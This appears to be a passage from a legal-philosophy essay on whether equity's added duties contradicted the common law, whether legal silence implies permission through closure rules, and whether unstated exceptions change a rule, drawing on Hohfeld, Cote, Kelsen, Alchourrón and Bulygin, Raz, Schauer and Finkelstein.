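The same thing can happen in the library, where the notice leaves readers free to keep a book until day 14. If the librarian orders one student to return a popular textbook by day 7, the student loses a week of that freedom. Hohfeld's definitions capture this loss, but the compliance test misses it because the student can obey both the notice and the order by returning the book early.

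Hohfeld's example concerned a life tenant. Suppose an uncle holds land for his lifetime, after which it passes to his nephew. Normally the uncle must not do lasting damage to the estate, which lawyers call waste. But the document that gives him the estate can say that he holds it "without impeachment of waste", which frees him from that liability at common law. The common law would then let him cut down an avenue of ornamental oaks and sell the timber, or even pull down the house. But Chancery would order the uncle to leave the oaks standing.

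In Hohfeld's terms, the uncle has a liberty at common law to cut the oaks, so he has no duty to his nephew to spare them. In equity he has exactly that duty, so common law and equity conflict over the same two people and the same trees. It would be hard to argue that the common law left the matter open, because the document expressly released the uncle from liability and the common-law judges gave effect to the release.

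The best reply is that the release was only meant to let the uncle make ordinary use of the estate. Some later law fits this reading. In *Baker v Sebright*, the court let a life tenant keep the proceeds of ornamental timber if the court itself would have ordered it cut to preserve and improve the rest. On this reading, Chancery's rule passes the purpose test. But the common-law judges did not read the release this way, which is why the nephew needed Chancery.

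Hohfeld's reasoning is hard to confine to oaks and country houses, because Chancery also stopped trustees from doing things they were free to do at common law. The conflict is therefore hard to dismiss as a minor exception to Maitland's thesis, which allowed for some conflicts. Hohfeld's reasoning is the most precise form of the argument from results. He later asked readers to suppose that a legislature today created a new court with power to stop people from enforcing their existing rights. Nobody would doubt that the legislature had changed the law, he argued, so there is no reason to describe Chancery differently.

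### Cote's defence of Maitland

About fifty years later, the Canadian lawyer J. E. Cote observed in *Ex Parte Maitland* (1965) that nobody seemed to have answered Hohfeld on logical grounds. He began by conceding more than Hohfeld had asked for. Chancery was slow and expensive, but people went there because it gave them results they could not get anywhere else. If different results are enough for a conflict, equity conflicted with the common law almost every time it applied. Cote therefore called Hohfeld "too timid" for confining the conflicts to a few odd cases such as waste.

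The trust shows how much Cote conceded. At common law, Ward could neglect the farm, strip it of everything valuable, burn down the buildings, or sell it to anyone. Chancery required him to look after the land and let Ruth benefit from it, and in a simple trust to transfer it to her if she asked. In relation to Ruth, he had lost most of what makes ownership valuable.

Cote nevertheless thought that Ward's legal right survived, and he began with how Chancery enforced its orders. A common-law court could settle a dispute over title by declaring the winner the owner. Until 1830 Chancery could only order the loser to transfer the land, and imprison him if he refused. If he still refused, its officers could take possession of the farm and apply the profits to what he owed. Chancery could also put Ruth in possession and forbid Ward to sue her for trespass. Ward held the legal title throughout, and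 Cote thought he could still exercise his legal rights if he was stubborn enough to disobey and accept the consequences.

The surviving right also had more ordinary uses. Trespassers on the farm were in the same legal position as before. If Ward sold the farm to someone who did not know about the trust, the buyer took it free of Ruth's claim. A buyer who did know still became the legal owner, but owed Ruth duties of his own. And if Ruth had behaved badly or waited too long, Chancery could refuse to help her, which left Ward with everything the common law gave him.

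Cote also rejected the idea that a rule is nothing more than the results it produces. He drew on H. L. A. Hart, who held that many legal rules are broad rules with exceptions, that a legal right is an intermediate step in a long process of reasoning, and that any statement of a rule presupposes a legal system in which it operates. Cote argued that legal and equitable rules could not logically conflict until the 1850s, because they operated in different contexts and governed what different judges and officials did.

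He had a more practical reason for keeping the two sets of rules apart. A trust might give one person the income from land for life and then pass the land to another. While the first person is alive, neither of them may move in, sell the land or tell the trustee how to run it. It is easy to describe the trustee as an owner with a few extra duties, but a single list of results combining all the legal and equitable rules would be long and have no obvious pattern. Cote compared the trustee to company directors, who control the company's property and owe duties to its shareholders. We do not usually say that the shareholders "really" own the property, or that the directors' duties conflict with their powers.

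He concluded that it is as logical to say that law and equity conflicted as to say that they did not. People will see a conflict if they look at the new duties between Ward and Ruth, but not if they look at the rights Ward still has, especially against everybody else.

### What the surviving right proves

The two sides were using different tests, so Cote's verdict is not the draw it sounds like. Hohfeld asked whether the common law and Chancery gave the same answer about what Ward may do to Ruth. Maitland and Cote mostly asked whether the common-law rule was still in force. A rule can be in force and still give way on a particular occasion. If a town suspends its speed limit on one street for a race, the limit still applies on every other street, but the suspension contradicts the limit on that street.

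Most of Cote's examples are like the other streets. The trespasser and the innocent purchaser are different people from Ruth, and if Ruth has behaved badly, the facts are different. These examples prove that Chancery did not repeal Ward's rights completely. Hohfeld could accept that, since his objection requires only a partial repeal.

The stubborn owner in prison is a better example for Cote, because he keeps his title in the same dispute he has lost. But keeping a title is different from keeping a liberty. If the uncle cuts down the oaks and goes to prison for it, this does not show that he was free to cut them, just as a thief's acceptance of his sentence does not show that he was free to steal.

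The argument from different contexts does not fully defend Maitland's position either. The judges sat in different courts, but the same uncle was subject to both, and he needed to know whether he could cut his avenue of oaks. A lawyer who told him only that he had a right to do so at common law would have given him dangerous advice.

Cote is more convincing on how to describe the law. His account explains why the innocent purchaser gets the farm, whereas a list of results would only record that he does. This gives lawyers a good reason to keep thinking of trustees as owners with added duties, and they can do so while accepting that some of those duties remove a freedom the owner would otherwise have.

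Harlan Stone, a law school dean who later joined the US Supreme Court, had proposed a similar division in 1918. He accepted that law and equity did not conflict in a narrow sense, because Chancery never restrained a common-law judge or denied that legal rules applied, but made the defendant give up the benefit of those rules. Stone thought they undeniably conflicted in a broader sense, since Chancery often adopted and acted on a different doctrine from the common-law courts. Bordwell, who read his paper to American law teachers in 1933, thought Stone's division had settled a dispute that was largely about words.

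That is mostly right about Maitland and Hohfeld, but the choice of words had mattered to earlier judges. Bordwell noted that equity judges had insisted there was no conflict, while common-law judges had insisted there was. The equity judges' view suited Chancery, the court making the additions, because it let Chancery change what happened to people without claiming authority to change the law. Bordwell also observed that the conflict becomes obvious again whenever equity tries something new. It is easy to regard an addition as a supplement once everyone has lived with it for a century.

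### One court with two sets of rules

After 1875 the same English judges applied both sets of rules, so Cote could no longer rely on separate courts. American states that had merged their courts faced the same difficulty. Hinton (1920), in *Equitable Defenses under Modern Codes*, argued that an equitable defence to a legal right had become a contradiction in terms, because a defence must defeat the claim to count as one, and any defence that does so has become a legal defence.

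Despite Hinton's dilemma, English judges did not treat the two kinds of rule as interchangeable. Steer (1963), in *The Present Status of Maitland's "Equity"*, discusses *Lavery v Pursell*, in which a man agreed to buy a building and remove it. The written contract was defective because it did not name the seller. The buyer took possession, which might have allowed him to rely on part performance, but he then delayed too long to get an order completing the sale. He asked for damages instead. Justice Chitty refused, because part performance helped only people for whom Chancery would have ordered the sale. Once the buyer had lost his claim in equity, the seller's common-law defence still held. This is the result one would expect on Cote's account, and it came from a court that administered both systems.

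*Central London Property Trust Ltd v High Trees House Ltd* (1947) supports both sides. The owner of a block of flats had leased it to a subsidiary for 99 years at £2,500 a year. In January 1940, with many flats empty because of the war, the owner agreed in writing to halve the rent. The flats were full again by early 1945, and the owner's receiver sued for the full rent for the last two quarters of that year. Justice Denning allowed the claim because the reason for the reduction had gone. He also said that a claim for the other half of the rent from the earlier years would have failed, and he welcomed this as a result of the "fusion of law and equity".

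Cote would say that the owner's right to £2,500 had survived, and the owner could enforce it again when the flats filled up. But on Denning's view the owner could never recover the other half of the rent for 1940 to 1944, about £6,250, so it would mean little to say that the right to that money survived. Steer was willing to speak of fusion if it meant that one court now handled everything, but he denied that the principles had merged.

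### Which legal rights an added duty contradicts

In *Avoiding Anarchy?*, McFarlane (2019) defends Maitland's view using Hohfeld's own method. McFarlane argues that Hohfeld's analysis of rights shows why it is inadequate to look only at results. Once we consider the form of each legal entitlement, McFarlane argues, the rules of law and equity do not conflict in most cases, and they serve distinct purposes. McFarlane applies this argument first to trusts and then to assignment, the transfer of a debt or similar claim from one person to another.

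Besides claims and liberties, Hohfeld's scheme includes powers and immunities, which help show why form matters. A power is an ability to change someone's legal position, and an immunity is protection from somebody else's power. A duty is the opposite of a liberty, but not of a power. Someone who has promised not to sell a painting has a duty not to sell it, but he still has the power to sell it, because if he does, the buyer becomes the owner. The scheme applies to Ward's farm as follows.

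| What Ward has at common law | Kind of right | Duty that Chancery adds | Does the duty contradict the right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers must keep off the farm | Claim | To use the farm for Ruth's benefit | No, strangers must still keep off |
| A sale by Ward makes the buyer the owner | Power | Not to sell for his own benefit | No, the sale still transfers ownership |
| Ruth cannot transfer the farm without him | Immunity | To transfer it to her if she is entitled to it | No, he remains the owner until he does so |
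| He may let the farm go to ruin | Liberty | To look after it | Yes, as between Ward and Ruth |

This is a better answer than Cote's draw. Chancery changed the result in every row, so every row is a contradiction under the outcome test, but only the last row is one under Hohfeld's definitions. If Hohfeld thought that any difference in results was a conflict, he claimed more than his definitions support. Maitland was right about most of what makes Ward an owner but wrong about Ward's freedom to neglect the farm.

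How much this damages Maitland's thesis depends on how strong one takes it to be. Penner (2022), in *Hohfeld's Equity*, describes Maitland as holding that law and equity are not in conflict "for the most part", and a claim of that kind can survive some counterexamples. Penner calls Hohfeld's article "an odd sort of piece" and notes that Hohfeld sets out his disagreement with Maitland in the first eight pages (of 35). McFarlane's chapter on equitable interests, published alongside Penner's in Balganesh, Sichelman and Smith's *Wesley Hohfeld A Century Later*, is subtitled "Two and a Half Cheers for Hohfeld", so defending Maitland evidently does not require rejecting Hohfeld's approach.

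Maitland's defenders could still try to explain away the last row of the table by arguing that a liberty is only the absence of a duty, and that the common-law judges held only that Ward had no duty at common law. On this view, he could still have a duty from another source. Similarly, if a man's club lets him stay until midnight but he has promised his wife to be home by ten, his promise does not contradict the club's rules.

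But the club has no view about what he owes his wife, whereas the common-law courts and Chancery were both deciding what English law required of Ward. Maitland himself called the common law a self-sufficient system, and Cote wrote that lawyers treated its rules as complete and governing every possible situation. If so, a common-law judge who found no duty was ruling that Ward could do as he liked with the farm, and Chancery's order reversed that ruling. The defence works only if the absence of a common-law duty left open what Ward could do with the farm.

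## The argument that a rule's silence already decides the case

On the argument from silence, Maitland is wrong about Ward's farm. If whatever the law does not forbid is permitted, the common law already permitted Ward to neglect the farm, and Chancery had no gap to fill.

The German law professor Ernst Zitelmann gave the argument its modern form in *Lücken im Recht* (*Gaps in the Law*, 1903). He argued that behind the particular rules that impose penalties and liabilities lies an unwritten general rule that people are otherwise free of both. Suppose a man plants a tree that blocks his neighbour's view, and no statute or precedent deals with views. On Zitelmann's account the general rule covers the case and the man owes nothing, though many lawyers would call this a gap. A judge who orders him to pay compensation is, on this account, making an exception to the general rule.

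Zitelmann still recognised some true gaps, where the law requires a decision but does not determine which one. If a library notice requires late readers to pay a fine but does not give the amount, the general rule cannot supply it. Charging nothing would contradict the notice, but any modest sum would be consistent with it. A librarian who sets the fine at fifty pence a day therefore fills the gap without overturning any rule.

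Hans Kelsen went further and denied that the law has gaps. This was unusual among legal positivists, who hold that what the law is depends on social facts such as enactment and custom. In *Regla de clausura y contingencia del derecho*, Sucar distinguishes two versions of Kelsen's argument. In his earlier books, from 1934 onwards, Kelsen held that whenever no particular norm applies to a case, a negative norm applies that permits whatever the law does not forbid. In the last edition of his *Pure Theory of Law*, he argued that if no general norm imposes the duty a claimant alleges, the court can still apply the legal order as a whole by dismissing the claim.

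Kelsen's example was an employee who causes damage while doing the employer's business, in a country where no norm makes employers pay for such damage. The court must dismiss the claim against the employer and allow only the claim against the employee. Kelsen wrote that a socialist will find this unsatisfactory and a liberal will find it entirely satisfactory. In his view, people who say the law has a gap here are objecting to the result it gives.

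### The argument in formal terms

Take some act, such as lending a borrowed book to a friend. In each case, a set of rules gives the act one of four values: required, forbidden, permitted (the person may do it or not) or undecided. Write R(c) for the value under the rules R in case c, and (R+S)(c) for the value once someone has added a norm S. The argument then runs as follows:

1. S is a pure supplement if it alters only undecided cases. In other words, (R+S)(c) = R(c) for every case c that R had already decided.
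2. A closure rule, such as "what is not forbidden is permitted", changes every undecided case to permitted.
3. If R includes a closure rule, it therefore leaves no case undecided.
4. Suppose S has some effect, so that (R+S)(c) differs from R(c) in at least one case. R had already decided that case, so S is not a pure supplement.
5. Under a closure rule, then, an addition either has no effect or contradicts an existing answer.

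The library notice, which requires readers to return books within 14 days, illustrates the closure rule's effect. The table is based on the reading that the notice does not settle what happens when the library is closed on day 14.

| What the reader does | Notice alone | Notice with closure rule | After the librarian's addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lends the book to a friend, who returns it on day 12 | Undecided | Permitted | Forbidden, under a new ban on lending books to others |
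| Returns it on day 15 because the library was closed on day 14 | Undecided | Permitted | Permitted, under the extension for readers who could not return a book |
| Returns it on day 40 after a stay in hospital | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted, under the same extension |

Without the closure rule, the ban on lending only supplements the existing rules, and so does the extension in the case of the closed library. If the closure rule is added, the ban removes a permission that readers already had, and the extension gives nothing to a reader who finds the library closed, because that reader was already free to come back the next day. The hospital case is a contradiction with or without the closure rule.

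The argument is therefore a much stronger objection to added duties than to added permissions. This is a problem for Chancery, because it mostly imposed duties on trustees like Ward. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who accepts that a set of rules contains a closure rule has to accept the conclusion for that set. But Zitelmann and Kelsen still needed to show that the law always contains a closure rule.

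### Counting the cases

In *Normative Systems* (1971), the Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin asked whether a particular set of rules solves a particular set of cases, because they thought the question of whether law in general has gaps was too vague. Their method is to pick an act and list the properties that the rule-maker treated as relevant to it. Each property is either present or absent, so n properties give 2^n cases. A gap is a case for which the rules imply no solution.

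A full solution has to settle both whether someone may do an act and whether she may refrain from it. If a rule permits her to hand over some land but nothing settles whether she may keep it, the case is only half solved.

Their main example concerns an owner who wants to recover land from a third party. Suppose Bruno has no right to Ana's land but transfers it to Carla. Must Carla give it back to Ana? Navarro, in *Normas permisivas y clausura de los sistemas normativos*, sets out the answer in a draft civil code for Brazil by the jurist Freitas. Three properties matter: whether Bruno acted in good faith, whether Carla did, and whether Carla gave anything in return for the land. The draft contains four rules:

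1. If Bruno acted in bad faith, Carla must return the land.
2. If Carla acted in bad faith, she must return it.
3. If Carla gave nothing for the land, she must return it.
4. If both acted in good faith and Carla paid, she may return it or keep it.

Three properties give 2^3 = 8 cases.

| Bruno in good faith | Carla in good faith | Carla paid | Must Carla return the land? | Rules that apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
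| Yes | Yes | Yes | No, she may keep it | 4 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | 2 and 3 |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | 1 and 3 |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | 1 and 2 |
| No | No | No | Yes | 1, 2 and 3 |

The rules solve all eight cases without a closure rule, so the draft is complete for these properties. If Freitas had forgotten rule 3, most gifts would still have an answer, because rule 1 or rule 2 would cover them. But if Bruno honestly gave the land to an honest Carla, no rule would apply. A judge could then decide for Ana or for Carla without changing the other seven answers. Alchourrón and Bulygin found a real gap in Argentina's civil code this way.

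The method also shows that some supposed gaps are really objections to the law. Suppose Carla bought the land in good faith from a dishonest Bruno and has built a house on it. A judge might feel that the draft has overlooked the house. Counting the house as a fourth property gives 16 cases, and Freitas's rules solve all of them, because they give the same answer with or without the house. Under those rules, Carla must return the land. Alchourrón and Bulygin called this an axiological gap, meaning that the rules contain a solution but someone thinks they should have drawn a further distinction. A judge who lets Carla keep the land because of the house contradicts the draft.

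Kelsen's remark about the socialist and the liberal blurs this distinction. Someone who dislikes a solution that the rules contain has found an axiological gap. But in Kelsen's example no norm deals with the employer's liability, so unless there is a closure rule, the socialist has found a case with no solution, rather than just an unwelcome one.

Alchourrón and Bulygin also distinguished gaps in the rules from difficulties in applying them. If nobody knows what day a parcel reached the library, they called this a gap of knowledge. If "returned" is too vague to settle whether a book left on the library's doorstep counts, they called this a gap of recognition. In both cases the notice covers books returned on time and late ones, and the librarian has to decide which kind this book is.

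Whether a rule has a gap depends on which properties are relevant, and these are easier to list for a civil code than for a sign on a wall. If the only thing that matters under the library notice is whether 14 days have passed, there are two cases, and the notice solves both. The reader who found the library closed is late. One can find a gap only by first reading the notice as making it relevant whether the reader could return the book. Alchourrón and Bulygin treat which properties a rule-maker made relevant as a question of fact, and which ones ought to be relevant as a question of values. With a one-sentence notice, it can be hard to answer the first question without relying on an answer to the second.

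### Two meanings of "permitted"

Kelsen could object that the honest gift had a solution even without rule 3, because nothing required Carla to return the land and she was therefore permitted to keep it. Alchourrón and Bulygin replied that this argument uses "permitted" in two senses. An act is permitted in the weak sense if no norm in the rules forbids it, and in the strong sense if a norm in the rules permits it. Strong permission requires a norm that somebody has made or that follows from norms somebody has made.

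Let α be a set of norms together with everything that follows from them. The principle that whatever is not forbidden is permitted can then mean either of two things, as Sucar explains:

- In the weak version, if α contains no norm forbidding an act, then α contains no norm forbidding it. This is always true, but it is trivial and does not decide any case.
- In the strong version, if α contains no norm forbidding an act, then α contains a norm permitting it. This would close every gap, but it is often false, because the absence of one norm does not bring another into existence.

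The strong version is true of a set of rules that contains a closure rule. But it cannot prove that every legal system is complete, because it assumes that every system contains such a rule. The weak version cannot prove this either. A case with no solution also has no prohibition, so every gap involves a weak permission.

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright did not want logic alone to guarantee that every system is complete, so in *Norm and Action* (1963) he stopped defining "permitted" as "not forbidden". Alchourrón and Bulygin showed that this was unnecessary. When a lawmaker issues a norm, "smoking is permitted" and "smoking is not forbidden" can mean the same thing. But when someone describes the lawmaker's norms, "there is no norm forbidding smoking" means something different from "there is a norm allowing it", and only the second reports something the lawmaker did.

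Navarro argues that the difference between permitting an act and saying nothing about it affects what other authorities may do. If the dean of a faculty allows student representatives to meet in the council room, the caretakers can't withdraw the permission, although the dean or the university council can. If the dean has never mentioned the room, a caretaker in charge of it can turn the students away without overruling anyone. Navarro concedes that the difference doesn't affect the reader's own conduct. Nobody can disobey a permission, so a reader who lends a book to a friend is in the same position whether the committee allowed it or never thought about it.

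The best answer to the argument from silence is that permitting something differs from not having considered it. Suppose a librarian bans readers from lending library books to friends. The ban contradicts the library committee's resolution if the committee has resolved that readers may lend them. If the committee has not considered lending, the ban restricts readers but takes away nothing the committee gave them.

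### Courts that dismiss the claim

Kelsen's later argument is harder to answer because it depends less on the word "permitted". Judges must rule even on a claim that no rule supports, and he thought they must dismiss it. Alchourrón and Bulygin saw this as a retreat in which Kelsen accepted weak permission and quietly redefined a gap. In his early work, a gap was a case to which no norm applied. Later it became a case in which a court could not apply the legal order at all, and there are no such cases because a court can always dismiss a claim.

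Sucar reads Kelsen more generously, using H. L. A. Hart's distinction between primary rules, which tell people how to behave, and secondary rules, which govern how officials make, change and apply primary rules. Kelsen may have meant that when no primary rule covers a case, a secondary rule requires the judge to reject the claim. That would work as a closure rule. But a positivist must hold that such a rule exists only where some social fact, such as legislation or the practice of judges, has created it. Kelsen treated it as a necessary feature of law, which his own theory does not allow.

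Sucar also imagines a system with a different secondary rule, which requires judges to decline to decide anything that the primary rules leave open. The primary rules do not mention cycling in parks. X asks a judge to stop Z from cycling in the park because it is dangerous for children, and Z asks for a ruling that he may ride. The judge declines both requests, so cycling remains neither permitted nor forbidden. X and Z could well end up fighting over it, and Sucar admits that the system would be precarious. Few modern countries let judges turn cases away like this, but one conceivable system is enough to show that closure is not a necessary feature of law.

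The example shows another weakness in Kelsen's position. Suppose the judge must rule on the merits and dismisses any claim that no rule supports. No rule supports X's claim, so the judge dismisses it, which means that Z may ride. But no rule supports Z's claim either, so the judge would have to dismiss it too, which would mean that Z may not ride. A judge can avoid the contradiction only by preferring freedom to restriction, and this preference is a further norm that someone has to adopt.

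A dismissal also does not always settle what the parties may do. If Ruth had complained to a common-law court that Ward was letting the farm go to ruin, and the court had dismissed her complaint, the dismissal might have meant that he was free to neglect the farm, or only that she had gone to the wrong court.

According to *Mind the (Legal) Gap. Completeness and Closure of Normative Systems*, Ruiz Manero and Bayón later defended a weaker form of the claim. They argue that any legal system is complete in a derivative sense, because the norms that tell judges how to decide are always complete even when the norms for citizens are not. The article replies that no logical or conceptual necessity makes the judges' norms complete either. It traces the opposite view to confusions such as mixing up norms with statements about norms, a mistake Alchourrón and Bulygin also found in the original argument.

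### Raz on silence

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz accepted that the law has gaps but denied that silence causes them. In his 1979 essay "Legal Reasons, Sources and Gaps", he argued that gaps arise when the law speaks "with an uncertain voice", because its terms are vague, or "with many voices", because it contains conflicting reasons that it doesn't rank. He thought judges have discretion in both cases but none when the law is silent, because closure rules then prevent a gap. He described these rules as "analytic truths rather than positive legal rules", so on his view no legislature has to enact them.

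Raz's argument uses the idea of a conclusive legal reason, one that settles what a person must do as far as the law is concerned. LR(p) means that the law gives someone a conclusive reason to do p, and L(not-R(p)) means that the law settles that there is no such reason. If silence caused a gap, neither would be true. But Raz held that whenever the law gives no conclusive reason to do p, legally there is no such reason. In symbols, not-LR(p) is equivalent to L(not-R(p)). A gap would then require LR(p) to be both false and not false, which is impossible.

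Navarro (2024), in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*, objects that Raz's closure rule excludes gaps by definition. Raz calls an act permitted when there is no conclusive reason against it, so the rule means only that what is not forbidden is not forbidden. This is the weak version of the principle again, a tautology that a judge cannot use to decide who should win.

They also disagree about cases where the law gives no conclusive reason for or against an act. Raz thought that in these cases the reasons on each side balance, so the law permits either course and leaves no gap. Navarro points out that Raz gives no argument or example to support this. The law also gives no conclusive reason either way about an act it has never dealt with. If no rule requires or forbids a reader to lend books to friends, it would be odd to conclude that the committee weighed the reasons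 on each side and found them equal.

Navarro also objects that the absence of a right does not show that a court must refuse to create one. Raz claimed that if one party demands a service from another and no law gives a right to it, the party making the demand has no right and should lose. This seems plausible because people who go to court usually ask it to enforce a right they already have. But Raz let judges make new law where the existing law is vague or conflicting. To deny them this power where the law is silent, he needed a rule that limits what judges may do, and by his own theory such a rule needs a social source.

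Criminal law often has such a source in the principle that there is no crime without a law. Navarro, citing the legal theorist Arend Soeteman, argues that private disputes are different because one party's right is always the other's wrong, and there is no reason to assume a judge must refuse compensation for every harm the law did not specifically forbid in advance. Navarro seems to have the stronger argument. Raz could reply that most courts do reject claims with no basis in existing law, but that would make closure a common practice and not an analytic truth.

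### Rules that are meant to be complete

Some lawmakers do adopt closure rules. Article 19 of Argentina's constitution permits whatever the law does not forbid, and Article 18 contains the principle that there is no crime without a law. Yet Sucar notes that Argentina's civil code ordered judges to decide every case, even where the law was silent or inadequate, by looking to the spirit of the law, similar laws and general principles. If Article 19 had already settled private disputes as well as criminal ones, these judges would seem to have had no gaps left to fill. Lawmakers can evidently close one part of the law and leave another open. A court might therefore have to acquit someone because the law is silent, but the same silence might not settle whether that person has to pay compensation.

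As Navarro explains, Alchourrón and Bulygin argued that only a permissive closure rule is sure to keep a consistent set of rules consistent. Suppose everything unregulated is forbidden, and the rules mention neither lending a book to a friend nor refraining from lending it. Readers then must not lend the book and must not refrain from lending it, whereas a permissive rule would let them do either. A prohibitive rule can avoid this problem by applying only to positive acts, as when an archive lets visitors bring in only pencils and paper.

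Even a permissive closure rule does not block every addition. It is a second-order rule, which applies only after someone has checked that no ordinary rule solves the case, so the permission it gives depends on the absence of any prohibition. Suppose the library committee adopts the rule "Readers may do anything our notices do not forbid" and later puts up a notice against lending books to friends. The notice forbids something that was permitted before, but it does not conflict with the closure rule, which does not rule out new notices. If the librarian imposes the same ban without any power to issue notices, the closure rule still permits lending, and the ban contradicts it.

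The argument from silence thus proves less than Zitelmann and Kelsen thought. If the rule-maker meant the rules to be complete, their silence on a question answers it, and whoever adds a duty without authority to make new rules contradicts them. If the rule-maker meant only to settle one question, such as when books are due, silence on other questions leaves them open. We can't tell by logic which the rule-maker intended. A numbered list headed "All the rules for borrowers" or a clause stating that a contract contains the whole agreement is good evidence of completeness, while a single sentence about 14 days is weak evidence.

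Rule-makers often don't consider whether their rules are complete. In that case there is no closure rule, unless a higher authority or an established practice supplies one, as commonly happens for punishments. Without one, if the librarian stops a reader from lending a book to a friend, the reader cannot fairly object that the notice permitted it. The reader can still complain that there was no warning, or argue that the committee never gave the librarian the power to make new rules.

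## Whether an unstated exception belongs to the rule or changes it

The argument from silence is about cases that a rule's words do not cover. The library notice does cover the reader who was in hospital on day 14, because it allows 14 days and the reader returned the book on day 40. A librarian who excuses the reader makes an exception that the notice does not mention. According to the argument from exceptions, making such an exception always changes the rule.

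H. L. A. Hart, whose account of rules Cote used to defend Maitland, thought that rules could have unstated exceptions and still bind people. In 1949 he borrowed the word "defeasible" from property law to describe legal rules that hold unless some condition defeats them. A signed contract, for example, is enforceable unless one of the parties signed under duress or was too young. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he accepted that some rules have exceptions nobody could list in full, but wrote that "a rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule." He imagined someone who promises to visit a friend and then finds that going would mean neglecting a person who is dangerously ill. Most people would accept this as a good reason to break the promise, and it is easy to think of others. Hart denied that people are therefore free to decide afresh each time whether to keep their word.

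Holton (2010) points out in *The Exception Proves the Rule* that vague wording does not explain Hart's example. Hart had just discussed whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers a child's bicycle, which is hard to settle because "vehicle" is vague. But a promise to visit a friend can be as clear as any promise, and the person who made it may still be right to stay with the patient. The hospital reader's case is similar, since day 40 clearly comes after day 14.

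### Schauer's case against exceptions

The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer thought there was less to exceptions than Hart supposed. He argued in "Exceptions" (University of Chicago Law Review, 1991), and again years later in a review of *Allowing for Exceptions* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that whether we see an exception depends on what words the language offers. Because English has the word "fornication", a lawmaker can write "No fornication", a rule with no apparent exceptions. Without that word, the lawmaker would have to ban sexual relations and make an exception for married couples, though the rule would forbid the same acts.

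The same goes for the library. Suppose librarians used the term "free days" for days on which a reader can get there. A notice that books are due "within 14 free days" would excuse the hospital reader without containing any exception.

Schauer extended this reasoning from exceptions that everyone already accepts to new ones. If an exception is only part of a rule's scope, then adding one changes the scope, so he saw "no difference between adding an exception to a rule and simply changing it". He accepted that rules can have exceptions, but denied that they could be "subject to exceptions added at the moment of application", in light of everything that seems relevant, and still be rules.

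Schauer argued that a rule that gave way whenever its purpose was not at stake would have no effect of its own. Greenawalt (1997), in *The Nature of Rules and the Meaning of Meaning*, explains this with Schauer's example of a restaurant that bans dogs to prevent disturbances. If the waiters admit every dog that seems quiet, they are applying the purpose directly and the ban might as well not exist. A rule in Schauer's sense gives people some reason to comply even when its purpose is not at stake. It also settles who decides, so an owner who doesn't trust the waiters to judge a dog's temperament can take that decision away from them by banning all dogs.

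Schauer thought judges could depart from a rule when following it would have a preposterous result, but he insisted that they were then changing the rule.

### The dilemma

Ronald Dworkin, another American legal philosopher, reached a similar position from the opposite direction. He held that an accurate statement of a rule would include all its exceptions, though it would often be clumsy to recite them. Putting the two together gives the argument from exceptions:

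1. The full content of a rule includes every exception to it.
2. The librarian excuses the hospital reader by relying on an exception for illness. Either the full notice already contained this exception or it did not.
3. If it did, the notice never made the book late, and the librarian has added nothing.
4. If it did not, the notice made the book late. A notice with the exception has different content, so it is a different rule.
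5. The librarian has therefore either added nothing or changed the rule.

The argument doesn't prove that the librarian was wrong to excuse the reader, but it gives a librarian who wants to avoid blame an obvious motive to choose step 3 and announce that the exception was there all along. No one could refute that claim from the text of a one-sentence notice.

The text gives more help when the rule-maker has listed some exceptions. Holton traces the saying that the exception proves the rule to Cicero's speech in defence of Balbus, a man from Gades (modern Cadiz) whose Roman citizenship his enemies had challenged. Several of Rome's treaties barred the other party's people from becoming Roman citizens, but the treaty with Gades did not. Cicero argued that the express bars implied a general policy of allowing it. By the same reasoning, a notice that said "except when the library is closed" would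 weaken the hospital reader's case, since the committee had thought about exceptions and listed only one. But the inference is not safe. In 1792 the English judge Lord Kenyon refused to draw it from a statute, because he thought anxious members of Parliament had added an exception for cases the statute would never have covered.

The argument is weakest at its first step. One can deny that all exceptions are part of the rule's content, or accept that a rule refers to its exceptions but deny that it has to list them.

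### Exceptions that come from another principle

In *When the Rule Swallows the Exception*, the legal theorist Claire Finkelstein (2000) argues that Schauer's and Dworkin's accounts eliminate exceptions, because they treat every qualification as either part of the rule or a change to it. She uses the example of a sign reading "Do not enter unless authorized personnel". The words after "unless" are part of the rule. But a doctor who goes in because someone behind the door is having a heart attack relies on a real exception, without any change to the sign.

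She built on Joseph Raz's idea that two valid rules can conflict and one can outweigh the other. The law forbids assault and permits self-defence. Raz treated these as separate rules, so that a person who hits an attacker does something the first rule forbids and the second allows.

Finkelstein then used Schauer's own terms to separate two ways a rule can fail. A failure is internal when applying the rule would not serve the rule's purpose, as with the quiet dog. She agreed with Schauer that anyone who makes an exception for this reason changes the rule, because a slightly different rule would have served the purpose better. A failure is external when some other rule or principle outweighs the rule. The rule then needs no correction, and the person who departs from it can still accept its authority. She thought Schauer mistakenly treated every exception as if it arose from internal failure.

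A qualification belongs to the rule if it rests on the same principle as the rule, and is an exception if it rests on a principle of its own. Under a law against driving without a licence, the lack of a licence is part of the offence, because driving is not in itself a harm the law is meant to prevent and having a licence is not a value that competes with anything. Self-defence is an exception to the law of murder, because killing is a harm even in self-defence, and the permission to kill an attacker has a separate basis in people's interest in their own lives.

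In American criminal law, the burden of proof can depend on this difference. The prosecution must prove every element of an offence beyond reasonable doubt, but a state may require the defendant to prove a separate defence. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the US Supreme Court allowed New York to make a defendant prove that he had killed under extreme emotional disturbance, because the legislature had drafted this as a defence. Finkelstein objected that a legislature could then relieve the prosecution of its burden by redrafting. *Patterson* is awkward for both sides of the argument. If the choice between "element" and "exception" decides who has to prove what, it is more than a matter of style, yet the legislature could make that choice by drafting, much as Schauer said.

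Luís Duarte d'Almeida, whose book Schauer was reviewing, argues that a rule and its exceptions differ only in who bears the burden of proof. At the library, the librarian would have to prove that the book came back after day 14, and the reader would then have to prove the hospital stay. Schauer found this convincing. But it covers only exceptions that the library already recognises. Schauer notes in his review, published in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that Duarte d'Almeida sets aside the question whether officials can always add new ones.

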